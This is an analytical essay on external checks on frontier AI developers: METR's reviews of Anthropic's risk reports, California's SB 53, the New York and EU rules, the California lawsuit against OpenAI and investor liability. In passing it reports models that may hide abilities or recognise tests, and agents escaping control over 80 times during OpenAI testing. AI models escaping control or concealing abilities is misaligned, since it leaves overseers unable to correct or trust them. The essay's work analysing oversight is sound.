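Boards and archives mostly depend on the company describing its own work accurately. Anthropic began letting METR check some of those descriptions in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later duties under the scaling policy. They judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models might act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. Early the next year, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot covered similar risks from the AI agents that the four companies use internally.

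METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and said it would review the text again if the revision changed its opinion, so the criticism seems to have affected the document itself.

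The next Risk Report, in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was also low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

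The last finding is the best argument for outside review, because nobody could have reached it from the published report. Anthropic had acknowledged some related doubts in its report, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument held together, but not whether Anthropic had described its systems correctly. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments.

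Anthropic has since offered better terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, plus company hardware and workspace. It also gave up any veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. When Amodei promised this access, he also called on every other leading developer to provide it, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

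Anthropic still controls much of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones. But METR says much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, and readers who haven't seen it cannot judge which is right.

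Gyges, the arrangement's most severe critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself discloses connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

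METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the charge that the two are too close, at least so far. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because evaluators without legal powers can find out that a company has broken a promise but cannot make it keep one. A bank that denies its supervisors access is breaking the law, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and suffer only embarrassment.

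### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. The full set of duties applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

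| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Continuous |
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change and a justification for it | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | On or before release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
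| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The law prohibits a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks any of these rules, including the duty to follow its framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

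The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and a breach of the framework is a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections don't cover other employees, who have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

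The duty to justify changes has two gaps. The law does not define a "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. And the 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company might publish its new rule after relying on it. Wrenfield could drop a testing requirement on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March, and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. The state could reply that Wrenfield was still bound by the framework on its website, and that its report on the model was misleading if it implied that the old tests had been done. The text of the law does not settle which side would be right.

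The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. If Wrenfield earns $60 million by releasing a model before the tests its framework requires, and a court counts this as one violation, the company keeps at least $59 million. A court might count more than one violation, and a public lawsuit would also hurt the company, but the fine alone would not change its decision to release early.

### Which document the law binds

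Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is separate from its better-known scaling policy. GovAI says the company published the framework to meet its statutory obligations. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company adopts under the law, so breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may not violate that duty.

The state could still argue that the scaling policy is a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it, because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. It could also rely on the ban on misleading statements about risk management, which isn't limited to one document, so Anthropic could not use the scaling policy to claim safeguards it doesn't have.

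A company can reasonably keep two documents, because it may want to set ambitious goals without making each one a legal liability. But the lesser-known document is the better place to start for anyone who wants to know which of Anthropic's safety promises a court could enforce, and it is worth comparing the two whenever either changes.

The law might also keep some reporting in place if a company stopped doing it voluntarily. GovAI finds that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies are expected to include in their quarterly summaries to California. If Anthropic stopped producing Risk Reports, the state would still receive its summaries, but the public would not, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

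A company can escape a statute only by persuading legislators to change or override it. Congress can pre-empt California's law, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a military contract could displace some of the duties it imposes. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have pre-empted so much state law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the California bill before it passed, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

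### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act resembles California's law, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that details how they can comply. Signatories must record how and why they changed a framework and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five working days, so the office should learn of a change well before California's deadline.

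The European penalties are also much larger. The Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine these developers to begin in August 2026, and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project made an early attempt to use the California law in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

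Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model, where it stated that the extra safeguards applied only in narrower circumstances.

That answer may well be right about what OpenAI's staff had meant, but it shows how a company can soften a rule without amending it. OpenAI wrote an unclear requirement, then explained what it meant in a document about the product whose release depended on that requirement. OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework and a justification if the explanation changed the rule, but had no such duty if it only stated what the rule had always meant. The law gives no test for telling the two apart, and only the attorney general can ask a court to decide.

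In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies mark their own work and are "also writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against." The group exists to find violations, so its conclusions deserve as much scrutiny as the companies' denials. But its allegation against OpenAI rests on a public text that anyone can check.

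After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the models involved seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. "I think a plain reading of it would say yes," Johnson told Fortune (2026). If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards before continuing development, and the law required OpenAI to follow the framework.

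In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not done so for its Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is as clear as the group says, this would be easier to prove than the February allegation, because a court would only have to check whether a document exists.

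### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. He sued on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities put an end to a public nuisance. The title page does not cite Senate Bill 53, but the bill could still enter the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200.

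The choice of laws probably has a lot to do with remedies. Senate Bill 53 offers the state only a civil penalty. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the court agreed, OpenAI could lose the profits it made by breaking a safety promise.

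Bonta's complaint is partly about broken promises. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. An amendment clause offers little defence against such claims, because they concern what OpenAI said about its practices at the time.

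OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

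The lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this size. In that time OpenAI released Astra and paused training twice. A court order would come too late to affect those decisions, but the possibility of one may influence later decisions.

### What investors could claim

When a company sells shares to the public, it takes on a duty to investors, who have a financial reason to sue and the means to do it. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem. For statements the company makes later, investors generally have to show that it lied or was reckless.

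Damages for a false statement in a prospectus can be far larger than California's penalty. Wrenfield sells 100 million shares at $20 each with a prospectus that states, "We have never released a model without outside testing." The statement turns out to be false, and the price falls to $14. Buyers could claim up to $6 a share, or $600 million in total, less any part of the fall that Wrenfield can prove had another cause.

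Anthropic had filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026 and went public the next month. A safety framework can give managers a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but a share offering gives them the opposite incentive, because investors can sue if the company leaves out a risk. This may help explain why Anthropic was more willing to say that its threshold for automating AI research had been met in a filing for the listing than in its assessment of a single model the day before.

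Like the FTC's deception test, though, investor law offers little against a company that made a promise sincerely and later withdrew it openly. Judges also tend to treat phrases like "we take safety seriously" as too vague for investors to rely on. Shareholders can recover only if they lose money, so they have no claim when dropping a safeguard raises the share price, even though the people it endangers may have a grievance.

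### The case against firm promises

Some people who care about safety think companies' promises should stay fairly easy to change, partly because early rules are often wrong. GovAI doubts that today's frameworks will remain adequate as models improve, and warns the industry against settling on one approach too soon. If a law had made Anthropic's first policy permanent, it would have preserved the policy's rushed testing cycle along with its pause commitment.

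GovAI adds that a firm rule with an escape clause can distort a company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the clause to avoid pausing, it would have had reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

The other objection is that companies will promise less if they can be penalized for breaking their promises. Suppose Wrenfield writes, "We will not release a model until outside experts have tested it for a month," while a competitor writes, "We consider outside testing where appropriate." If both release a model after a week of testing, only Wrenfield has broken its framework and risks a fine, so its lawyers will recommend the competitor's wording next time.

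Senate Bill 53 answers the first objection well. A company may strengthen or weaken its framework at any time without permission, provided it publishes the new text and a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to be convincing. Anthropic published reasons when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and when it rewrote its framework in February 2026, so a duty to give reasons would not have prevented either change. The duty would do more to restrain a company that edits its framework silently, as Wrenfield did with its privacy policy.

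The law is more vulnerable to the second objection. It lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, so Wrenfield's competitor cannot leave out testing. But it only requires the company to describe its approach to each subject, and a vague approach is hard to violate. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum standards, but they would risk writing early mistakes into law.

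Companies could also make promises they are less likely to regret. GovAI suggests that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Such promises cost relatively little, and a company can keep them whatever its competitors do.

Another option is to let companies amend their frameworks but apply each change only to models whose training starts afterwards. The FTC took a similar approach to old customer data in its privacy cases. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model the standard covered. However, a developer that found a mistake in its rules during a training run would have to follow them until the next run, unless a regulator could approve an exception.
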